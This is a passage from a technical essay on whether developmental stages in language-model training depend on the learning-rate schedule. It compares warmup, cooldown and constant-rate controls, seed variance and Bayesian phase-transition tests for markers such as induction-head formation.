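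A transition that depends on the number of tokens should occur at the same token count in both runs, while one that depends on accumulated learning rate should occur 78.6 million tokens later in the warmup run. This delay would be shorter for transitions that occur before step 192 of the baseline, because the warmup run reaches them while its learning rate is still rising. The table gives both predictions in millions of tokens, assuming a constant baseline learning rate.

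| Marker | Baseline mean (range) | Prediction from tokens | Prediction from accumulated rate | Observed with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 116.3 (113.0–122.9) | 116.3 | 194.9 | 186.8 |
| Top-1 frequency | 234.3 (211.4–255.6) | 234.3 | 312.9 | 191.7 |
| Pairwise ranking | 247.4 (240.8–255.6) | 247.4 | 326.0 | 255.6 |

The support transition moved by 70.5 million tokens, about 90 percent of the shift predicted from accumulated rate. Pairwise ranking moved by 8.2 million tokens, which is within the spread of the baseline seeds and consistent with the token prediction. Top-1 frequency came 42.6 million tokens earlier, which is inconsistent with both predictions.

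The markers appeared in the same order, but the gap between support and top-1 frequency shrank from 118 million tokens to 4.9 million. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is sensitive to the schedule. Pairwise ranking still came well after support.

Warmup could in principle make a transition happen earlier, because it does more than slow a run down. Topollai and Choromanska show this for gradient descent on a quadratic loss, where each step at learning rate η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature h by |1 − ηh|. If ηh at the peak rate is 0.1 in one direction and 1.9 in another, both errors shrink by 10 percent per step at that rate. Averaged over the warmup, the error in the flatter direction shrinks about half as fast as at the peak rate, but the error in the steeper direction shrinks about ten times as fast, because smaller steps overshoot less. A marker that depended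 on the steeper direction could therefore appear sooner with a warmup.

Their language-model results fit this account. At high peak learning rates, runs with a longer warmup could start out worse but end up better, and the best 128,000-step runs had warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 steps. If warmup only set a run back by W/2 steps, the shortest stable warmup would always be best.

### Thresholds that move with the run

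The dating rule could also have produced the early top-1 transition. It takes both M₀ and M_max from the run it is dating, so changing the schedule can change the threshold.

The baseline scores start well above chance, so the first measurement probably came after some training. The earliest text sample Müller and colleagues print is from step 12, at 4.9 million tokens. By then, the warmup run would have accumulated only a fifth of one step at the peak rate, and its scores might still be close to chance. The table shows how the thresholds would change if the warmup run started at chance and reached the same peak.

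| Marker | Chance | Baseline start | Peak | Threshold from baseline start | Threshold from chance | Baseline gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.500 | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.836 | 85% |
| Top-1 frequency | 0.115 | 0.362 | 0.464 | 0.454 | 0.429 | 66% |
| Pairwise ranking | 0.500 | 0.695 | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.730 | 58% |

The support threshold barely changes, but both frequency markers would pass the test after about 60 percent of the baseline gain instead of 90 percent. They would seem to come much earlier even if the model learned at exactly the pace that accumulated rate predicts.

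The end of the token window has a similar effect. When Müller and colleagues extended one run, top-1 frequency peaked at 452 million tokens, after the 354-million-token window had ended. By the end of that window, the warmup run had accumulated only as much learning rate as the baseline had at 275 million tokens. If top-1 frequency was still rising then, the warmup run's highest score would be lower, and so would the threshold. Support peaked at 265 million tokens in the extended run, so the window affects support less.

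The check is therefore reasonable evidence that the support transition follows accumulated rate, but it doesn't show what the frequency transitions follow. A fixed threshold for each marker would remove both problems. For example, the researcher could find the first checkpoint in each run where top-1 frequency exceeds 0.454. If the warmup run never exceeded it, the window would need to be longer.

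Checkpoint spacing also limits the result. All the reported transition times are multiples of about 4.9 million tokens, which suggests a checkpoint every 12 steps. That is fine enough to detect a shift of 192 steps, but the remaining gap between support and top-1 frequency is exactly one interval, so the true gap could be anywhere between 0 and 24 steps. Wider spacing could hide the shift completely. With checkpoints only at powers of two, a support transition at step 284 (the baseline mean) and one at step 476 (the accumulated-rate prediction) would both have appeared at step 512.

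Varying the warmup length would give a stronger test. With warmups of 128, 256, 384 and 512 steps, a transition tied to accumulated rate should move by 64, 128, 192 and 256 steps, while one tied to tokens should not move. Müller and colleagues report about four minutes of training per run on eight H100 GPUs. Three seeds at each warmup length, extended to 1,200 steps to avoid the window problem, would take a little over an hour on the same hardware.

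### Steps, tokens, accumulated rate or loss

Steps and tokens are interchangeable measures of training only while the batch size is constant. If it changes, neither reliably predicts when induction heads form. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, the step at which these heads start to form is proportional to the batch size raised to the power −0.37. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) measured an exponent of −0.33 in a different kind of experiment. By these estimates, doubling the batch size makes the heads form after 20 to 23 percent fewer steps but 55 to 59 percent more tokens.

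A batch-size schedule can have much of the same effect as a learning-rate schedule, which is a further reason to keep the batch size fixed in a stage control, even when the learning rate is constant. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) reports that, for a 50-million-parameter language model trained on one billion tokens, a constant learning rate with a well-chosen batch-size schedule performed about as well as a cosine or WSD learning-rate schedule.

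Accumulated learning rate corrects for differences in pace, but it can fail, as it does for the steep direction in the quadratic example and for Qu and Liu's two runs at 6 × 10⁻⁴. Networks matched on accumulated rate have also seen different amounts of data. By the time Müller and colleagues' warmup run reaches the same accumulated rate as a baseline checkpoint, it has trained on 78.6 million more tokens.

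The loss already reached can serve as a measure of training progress, but because of jitter it also depends on the current learning rate. It worked for Alimisis and colleagues, who found that curvature turned from falling to rising at the same loss under several constant rates. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) uses the loss's dependence on the schedule to predict loss curves. It fits a formula to curves from constant, cosine and two-stage schedules, then applies it to other schedules, including WSD. Matching runs on loss is safer after a cooldown or weight averaging has removed most of the jitter from both.

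Comparing networks at equal token counts with identical data order is the best default because both have then seen the same examples in the same sequence, which rules out differences in data. Singular learning theory also supports this choice. When training uses each example once, the number of tokens seen is the closest counterpart to the sample size n in the free energy formula. A network that followed the posterior exactly would go through its transitions at the same token counts under any schedule. Real training can depart from this, as the support transition shows.

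Comparing runs at equal token counts can make a slow run look like one that lacks a structure. At 150 million tokens, Müller and colleagues' baseline run had passed the support transition but the warmup run had not, although it did soon afterwards. A researcher can check for this by plotting each run's whole marker curve, first against tokens and then against accumulated learning rate. If the curves line up in the second plot but not the first, the runs probably differ only in pace.

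### Paired constant and cosine runs

In *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs*, Gokden (2026) compared paired training runs at equal token counts. PLDR-LLMs are language models whose attention includes an extra learned matrix. Gokden trained small versions at four widths, with three seeds for each. Both runs in a pair had the same initial weights, data order and 128-step warmup. After warmup, the learning rate stayed constant in one run and followed a cosine down to 10 percent of its peak by step 1,024 in the other. The saved measurements in each pair matched bit for bit through step 128, as they should if the pairing worked.

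The cosine schedule gave a lower final loss in all 12 pairs, by 0.02 to 0.32 nats. The structural marker was the row ratio, the share of the learned matrix's energy that comes from differences between its rows. It was higher with cosine in eight pairs and lower in four. At the smallest width, it was higher in all three pairs, by 0.06 to 0.17. At the two largest widths, the differences had mixed signs and were no bigger than 0.012, so the schedule reliably lowered the loss without reliably changing the row ratio. We would expect this result if the schedule lowered the loss without changing the network's structure, though structures that the row ratio doesn't measure may have changed.

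Gokden also measured how much certain internal values changed late in training. They changed less with the cosine schedule in 11 of the 12 pairs, but more per unit of accumulated learning rate in all 12.

Jitter could produce part of that reversal even if the cosine networks were not learning faster. Over the last 256 steps, a cosine run accumulates about 16 percent as much learning rate as a constant run. Jitter in steep directions shrinks only with the square root of the rate, so it would fall to about 40 percent of its level in the constant run. Relative to accumulated learning rate, jitter alone would therefore make the cosine run appear to move 2.5 times as fast (40/16). The measured ratios range from 1.5 to 9.8, so jitter probably does not explain the whole effect.

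The learning rates in Gokden's two runs also differ throughout training after step 128. By the end, the cosine run has a lower current rate than the constant run, has accumulated only 58 percent as much learning rate, and has followed a different path. Any of these differences could affect the row ratio. The existing measurements could partly separate them. The constant run reaches the cosine run's final accumulated rate at about step 621, and Gokden recorded the models every 32 steps, so comparing the finished cosine model with the constant one at steps 608 and 640 would remove most of the difference in accumulated rate.

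The paired design is worth copying, but the results are weak evidence about training stages in ordinary transformers. The architecture is unusual, every width uses the same three seeds, and each run trained on only 32,768 short examples. Gokden compared schedules at the end of training and did not determine when any transitions occurred.

### A proposed law for the rate at which circuits form

Dong's paper, published in July 2026, offers a theory of what the learning rate should do to timing. Dong proposes that a circuit forms at a rate

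J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and ν is the frequency of attempts. K is the number of parts still missing, which must all form at the same time, and β is the penalty for each. D is the rate at which partly formed circuits break down. σ(c), which is unrelated to the masked fraction above, depends on the concentration c of relevant examples in the data and is zero below a minimum concentration.

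In this theory, the data mix drives circuit formation and the learning rate only changes the pace. With a fixed data mix, a circuit should take more tokens to form at a lower learning rate, but the rate should not change whether it eventually forms. This would explain a shift like that of the support transition in Müller and colleagues' warmup run. But Dong's fitted constants include an exponent for batch size and none for learning rate, so the theory does not predict how far a transition should move.

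Some of Dong's own measurements also suggest that the learning rate affects more than the speed of training. In a small controlled model, a 60-fold deterioration in circuit formation remained after rescaling training time to account for the learning rate. Dong takes this as evidence that the learning rate can't act like a temperature that helps circuits form. It is also a reason to doubt that accumulated learning rate alone can predict when they form.

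The schedule might also determine whether a circuit forms when the data change during training. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text and then added passages with repeated tokens, which encourage induction heads. The heads formed when the plain-text stage lasted 1,200 steps, but when it lasted 3,600, they did not form in the next 4,400 steps. If the learning rate also controls how quickly the model loses the ability to form these heads, a slower schedule could preserve that ability for longer. The same data change at the same token count could then produce induction heads under one schedule but not another.

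The best evidence for the theory concerns the relative timing of two attention heads. Using five public models from the Pythia family, Dong estimated that an induction head appears 1.24 times as late as the previous-token head it depends on. Applied unchanged to six other models, this ratio gave a median error of 5 percent. Other thresholds and ways of interpolating between checkpoints gave median errors of 4.4 to 13 percent. The forecasts were successful, but Dong could not change the schedules of the models. The theory is also the work of a single independent researcher, covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and rests partly on a mathematical assumption that Dong says is unproved for transformers. It therefore offers predictions to test but does not yet justify expecting a particular shift.

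The fixed ratio suggests a test. Suppose the two heads appear at steps 1,000 and 1,240 without a warmup. If the learning rate only affects how fast the heads form, adding a 1,000-step warmup should delay both by 500 steps, to 1,500 and 1,740. The ratio would fall to 1.16 in steps or tokens but stay at 1.24 in accumulated learning rate.

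## What each control isolates, and how to combine them

The controls in the previous sections change different parts of training, so a stage can pass one and fail another. The table compares the controls on the four properties of a stage: presence, order, timing and abruptness.

| Control | Changes | Holds fixed | Tests | Characteristic false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | the rate at every step | data, network, Adam's settings | presence and order; timing, if there are runs at several rates | a marker looks absent because the run was too short or unstable |
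| Cooldown branch | the rate after the fork | everything before the fork | presence; abruptness of a loss drop | noise removal looks like new learning |
| Reset of Adam's moments | the optimizer's memory at one step | weights, data, scheduled rate | timing and abruptness of one boundary | the jolt of the reset moves the marker |
| Schedule-free training or averaging | the weights under evaluation and, in schedule-free training, the updates too | a constant rate after warmup | presence without decay; order | a sudden change looks late and gradual |
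| Matching by tokens | only the choice of checkpoints to compare | the amount of data seen | order and timing | a slow run looks as if it lacks a structure |

None of these controls is enough by itself. A constant learning rate leaves Adam's moment estimates in place, and resetting them also changes the step sizes. A cooldown branch still carries the effects of the warmup in its parent run. Averaging makes it harder to tell when a change happened, and matching by tokens leaves the accumulated learning rates unequal.

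### A combined design for one loss drop

Suppose a two-layer language model trains for 15,000 steps. Its learning rate rises to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps, stays there until step 12,000 and then falls linearly to zero. During the decay, the loss drops by 0.10 and an induction head forms. The highest prefix-matching score of any head rises from 0.03 to 0.60, crossing 0.3 at step 13,000. The decay may have caused the drop in loss, the formation of the head, both or neither. All numbers in this design are illustrative.

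| Run | Learning rate | Added steps per seed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | as described | 15,000 | baseline |
| Parent | stays at 0.001 from step 12,000 to 30,000 | 18,000 | does the head need the decay? |
| Forks at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 | linear cooldown over 3,000 steps | 9,000 | what does a decay do at other times? |
| No warmup | 0.001 for 30,000 steps | 30,000 | does the head need the warmup? |
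| Half rate | same warmup, to 0.0005, then constant | 30,000 | do steps or accumulated rate set the timing? |
| Resets at 8,000 and 12,000 | original, after a 20-step re-warmup | 20,000 | does Adam's memory set the timing? |
| Rate cut at 6,000 | 0.0003 for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | positive control |
| Text with few repeats | original | 15,000 | positive control |

The reset procedure includes matching branches that get the re-warmup but no reset. The reset at step 8,000 is a placebo, because Adam's averages have almost fully recovered by step 12,000. Averaging the parent's checkpoints over 1,000-step windows needs no further training.

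The half-rate run tests whether timing depends on the number of tokens or on the accumulated learning rate. In the original run, the score crosses 0.3 when the accumulated learning rate reaches 12.3. The half-rate run should cross 0.3 at about step 13,000 if the number of tokens sets the timing, and at about step 25,200 if the accumulated learning rate does. For the parent, the two predictions are less than 200 steps apart, so that run mainly tests presence.

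The positive controls check that the measurements can be used to identify a change caused by the schedule. Cutting the learning rate at step 6,000 should lower the loss quickly and leave the prefix-matching score flat. If the score rises, it is responding to jitter and isn't evidence of new structure. Training on text with few repeats provides the same check during the original decay. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form when only 30 percent of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. Any loss drop in such a run must have a cause other than induction heads, and its size gives a rough estimate of how much the decay can lower the loss without them.

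The researcher should use pilot seeds to fix the markers and thresholds before looking at the new runs, then leave those seeds out of the analysis. The score should be the highest among all heads, not that of a particular head, because Wang and colleagues found one induction head in some seeds and two in others, in different positions. The researcher should also record previous-token scores and the bigram score, since a claim about order needs more than one event.

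A suitable rule places the onset at the first checkpoint that scores above 0.3 and is followed by three more above 0.3. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the score curve and take the first bend as the onset. Their rule doesn't depend on a threshold, so it makes a good secondary check. If the two rules give different verdicts, the researcher should report both.

With eight seeds, the whole design takes 1.1 million steps. At the speed Hoogland and colleagues report for their small language model, those steps would take about five and a half days on one A100 graphics processor.

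### How much transition times vary between seeds

Eight seeds is more than many of these studies used, but transition times vary enough to justify it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) analyzed language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, where the seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. They computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their norm and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. A transition is the step at which a run moves to a new state.

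*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives comparable figures for grokking, from ten configurations with five seeds each. The table also includes the three-seed measurements by Aoyama and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues.

| Transition | Seeds | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics, 14 to 160 million parameters (van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 | 0–14% |
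| Weight statistics, 410 million parameters (van der Wal and colleagues) | 8 | 4–126% |
| Induction-head onset (Aoyama and colleagues) | 3 | 2–16% |
| Support and frequency (Müller and colleagues) | 3 | 3–9% |
| Grokking (*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*) | 5 | median 8%, maximum 18% |

The induction-head figures are approximate. They are based on the assumption that Aoyama and colleagues list base-10 logarithms, which fits their formula. Checkpoints near those onsets were also far apart (11 to 79 percent of the onset time), so the lines were fitted to few points.

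The largest grokking variation came from a configuration near the boundary where networks stop grokking. There, whether a network generalized within the 150,000 steps allowed could depend on chance. A stage control that weakens a structure may push it towards such a boundary, so the spread measured under the original schedule can underestimate the spread under the altered one.

The 410-million-parameter models varied widely even when the two seeds with loss spikes are excluded. A study of three seeds chosen at random from the ten would have missed both of those seeds 47 percent of the time. At 160 million parameters, the first transition came at the 2,000-step checkpoint in every seed, but checkpoints around that step were 1,000 steps apart, so small differences would not show. The learned representations also changed fastest at about step 2,000, which van der Wal and colleagues identify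 with the end of warmup. The seeds may therefore agree because they share a schedule.

Variation between seeds can also grow later in training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data. The susceptibility curves had fairly consistent shapes across four seeds, but they differed most after the curves for different kinds of token had separated. A pilot study of an early marker could therefore underestimate the variation in a later one.

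### Pairs, intervals and missing onsets

The two runs in a pair should have the same initial weights and data order. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair, which removes any variation that the runs share. If those differences have standard deviation s, the half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval for their mean is

t · s/√N,

where N is the number of pairs and t comes from Student's distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. With s at 10 percent of the onset time, the half-width is 25 percent for three pairs, 12 percent for five and 8 percent for eight.

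Presence needs a different test, because a marker that never appears has no onset to subtract. Suppose the head forms in the cooled branch but not in the parent in all N seeds. A two-sided sign test then gives a p-value of 2/2ᴺ, which is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.03 for six and 0.008 for eight. Three seeds can't reach the usual 5 percent level even when all three show the same result. A seed that hasn't crossed the threshold by step 30,000 should count as "not yet formed", because entering 30,000 as its onset would understate the delay. Each seed counts only once, however many branches it has, because its branches share a parent.

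The warmup comparison by Müller and colleagues shows why this matters, since it compared a single warmup run with three baseline seeds. If warmup leaves the spread unchanged, 95 percent of single new runs should fall within about five baseline standard deviations of the baseline mean, which is 28 million tokens for the support transition and 110 million for top-1 frequency. The support transition came 70.5 million tokens late, well outside its range, but the top-1 transition came 42.6 million tokens early, well within its range, so chance could explain the top-1 shift.

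Pairing does not always reduce the noise. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares versions of an image-recognition system over three seeds. For one pair of versions, the average difference in accuracy was −0.033 percentage points, with an interval from −1.786 to 1.719. That interval implies a standard deviation of 0.71 for the paired differences, compared with about 0.53 for unrelated runs with the same individual spreads. Pairing helps only if a seed shifts both runs' accuracy in the same direction, and three seeds are too few to tell whether it does.

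For induction heads, the initial weights may matter more than the data order. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), changing the data order made little or no difference, while some results varied slightly with the initial weights. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also suggests this. It took the influential examples in the window where a head formed and replaced them with influential examples from earlier or later in training, which worked too. Matching the data order is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort.

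### Result patterns and verdicts

The loss drop and the induction head may get different verdicts, so the table lists them separately.

| Result | Loss drop | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Every fork's loss falls by about 0.10, and scores in the fork from step 4,000 stay at chance. The parent forms a head near step 13,000 with little change in loss. | schedule-made | schedule-independent, if the other runs agree |
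| The forks' losses barely fall. The parent forms a head near step 13,000 and its loss drops by about 0.10. | mostly due to the head | schedule-independent, if the other runs agree |
| The parent and its averaged weights stay at chance until step 30,000. The forks from steps 8,000 and 16,000 form heads. | partly schedule-made | schedule-triggered |
| The parent forms a head only at step 20,000, but its averaged weights score 0.2 from step 9,000. The fork from step 8,000 forms a head. | partly schedule-made | unresolved |

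The head's formation counts as schedule-independent only if the head also forms in the no-warmup and half-rate runs, after the previous-token heads and at a point predicted by either token count or accumulated learning rate. The verdict should include which of the two predicted it. If the reset at step 12,000 moves the onset and the placebo reset doesn't, Adam's accumulated state affects when the head forms, even though it forms either way.

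The last row is ambiguous because the averaged weights contain something that the parent's latest weights do not show. The parent may already have had a working head that jitter obscured, or it may have had only part of one, which the cooldown then completed. The head's formation depends on the decay only in the second case.

Disabling the candidate head in the averaged weights would show whether it already helps to predict repeated text. Another test is to cut the learning rate abruptly at step 9,000. If jitter was the only obstacle, the score should rise as quickly as the loss falls, but it should take longer if the network still has to finish forming the head. If both tests are inconclusive, the right conclusion is that the question is unresolved.

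### Sharpness may depend on the hyperparameters

Abrupt changes may be an artefact of poor hyperparameters, and a better-tuned network might learn the same things gradually. Grokking provides good evidence for this. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the Hu groups in earlier sections) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with 40 seeds. Some runs generalized thousands of epochs before others.

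They then restored layer normalization, which the original experiment had left out, and reduced the batch size. The network learned about 30 times faster, the gap between memorization and generalization shrank greatly, and the results were no longer sensitive to the seed. They also created instability in an image classifier that had behaved almost identically across 40 seeds. After they removed its batch normalization and residual connections, some runs took about 3,500 steps to converge and others about 7,300.

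The grokking experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The text lists layer normalization and batch size, and a figure caption also mentions a lower learning rate. But the experiment does show that sharpness can depend on the training setup. The stabilized networks still memorized before they generalized.

Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on induction heads also separate sharpness from timing. When they increased the share of passages with repeated token pairs, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply (rank correlation 0.93), but its onset did not clearly move (−0.64, p = 0.12). They tested few settings, so they could have missed a real shift. Still, the steepness evidently depends on the data as well as on the optimizer.

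A claim about a stage is therefore safer if it rests on whether the stage appears and where it falls in the sequence. But researchers can establish the sequence only when they can tell the events apart, and in Xu's grokking experiments, memorization and generalization overlapped at high learning rates.

To study how sharply the marker rises, one can plot it against the distance the weights have traveled, summed between checkpoints, instead of against training steps. A rise that is steep in steps but gradual in distance probably comes from larger updates. Averaging the weights over short windows first keeps jitter from inflating the distance.

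### The schedule may help select the solution

Another objection is that removing the schedule produces a different network. If warmup or decay helps determine which solution training finds, a constant-rate run shows how a different solution develops.

This is sometimes true, and the schedule-triggered verdict covers it. If the head forms under the original schedule in all eight seeds and never in long, stable runs at a constant rate, it is still a real structure. The result rules out only the claim that the data and architecture produce it under any schedule. A researcher explaining the original network should study the schedule as one of the causes.

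This objection applies less to cooldown branches than to complete retraining, because the parent and the branch are the same network until the fork. For the other runs, the researcher can check how much the solutions differ by cooling both networks fully and comparing their markers, losses and behavior on unusual inputs.

The right baseline for that comparison is how much networks trained from different seeds differ under the original schedule. In Wang and colleagues' work, the number and location of induction heads varied between seeds, but groupings of heads based on LLC curves from one seed mostly carried over to the others. Two networks can therefore have the same kinds of heads without matching head for head. If changing the schedule alters the network no more than changing the seed does, the objection is weak.

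### From a structural change to a Bayesian transition

If the induction head passes every control, the researcher has good evidence of a structural change that doesn't depend on the schedules tested. That is not yet evidence of a Bayesian phase transition, because the controls compare training runs and don't measure how a posterior divides its probability between two regions.

Some structural changes have no obvious Bayesian counterpart. To leading order, when a network moves from one region to another, the free energy changes by

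ΔF = nΔL + Δλ log n,

where n is the sample size and ΔL and Δλ are the changes in loss and LLC. The posterior can switch at some n > 1 only if ΔL and Δλ have opposite signs. If the loss and the LLC both fall, the new region has the lower free energy at every such n, and there is no critical sample size. Something like this happened in regression stages 3 and 4 of Hoogland and colleagues' experiment, where the estimated LLC fell while predictions on typical sequences improved. They describe a full theoretical account of such stages as an open problem.

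The toy model of superposition provides a case with exact values. Besides the pentagon and the hexagon, Chen and colleagues list a variant of the pentagon in which the omitted feature has a small positive bias. Its loss is 0.06180 and its λ is 8.5. The hexagon has the same λ and a loss of 0.04819, so moving from the variant to the hexagon gives

ΔF = −0.01361n.

The hexagon is favored at every n, so the posterior has no leading-order transition. A training run that made this move would still change the network's structure, and might do so under every schedule.

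The lower-order terms could still produce a transition. If they favored the variant by 2.75, the constant that Chen and colleagues used for the pentagon and the hexagon, the posterior would switch at about n = 202. The formula's leading terms can't determine whether a transition occurs at small sample sizes, so the posterior has to be sampled.

To establish a Bayesian transition for the induction head, a researcher would need to identify the regions of weight space with and without it, estimate the loss and LLC of each, and predict the critical n. They would then need to sample the posterior on both sides of that n and show that it moves from one region to the other. Chen and colleagues could do this because their network was tiny and they could calculate the LLCs exactly. The usual LLC sampler can't do this for a transformer, because the penalty that keeps it near a checkpoint prevents it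 from comparing distant regions.

A partial test that takes less compute would be to train separate networks to convergence on data sets of increasing size and look for a size above which the head appears. But the solution would still depend on the optimizer, so a missing head could mean that the posterior doesn't favor it or that training failed to find it.
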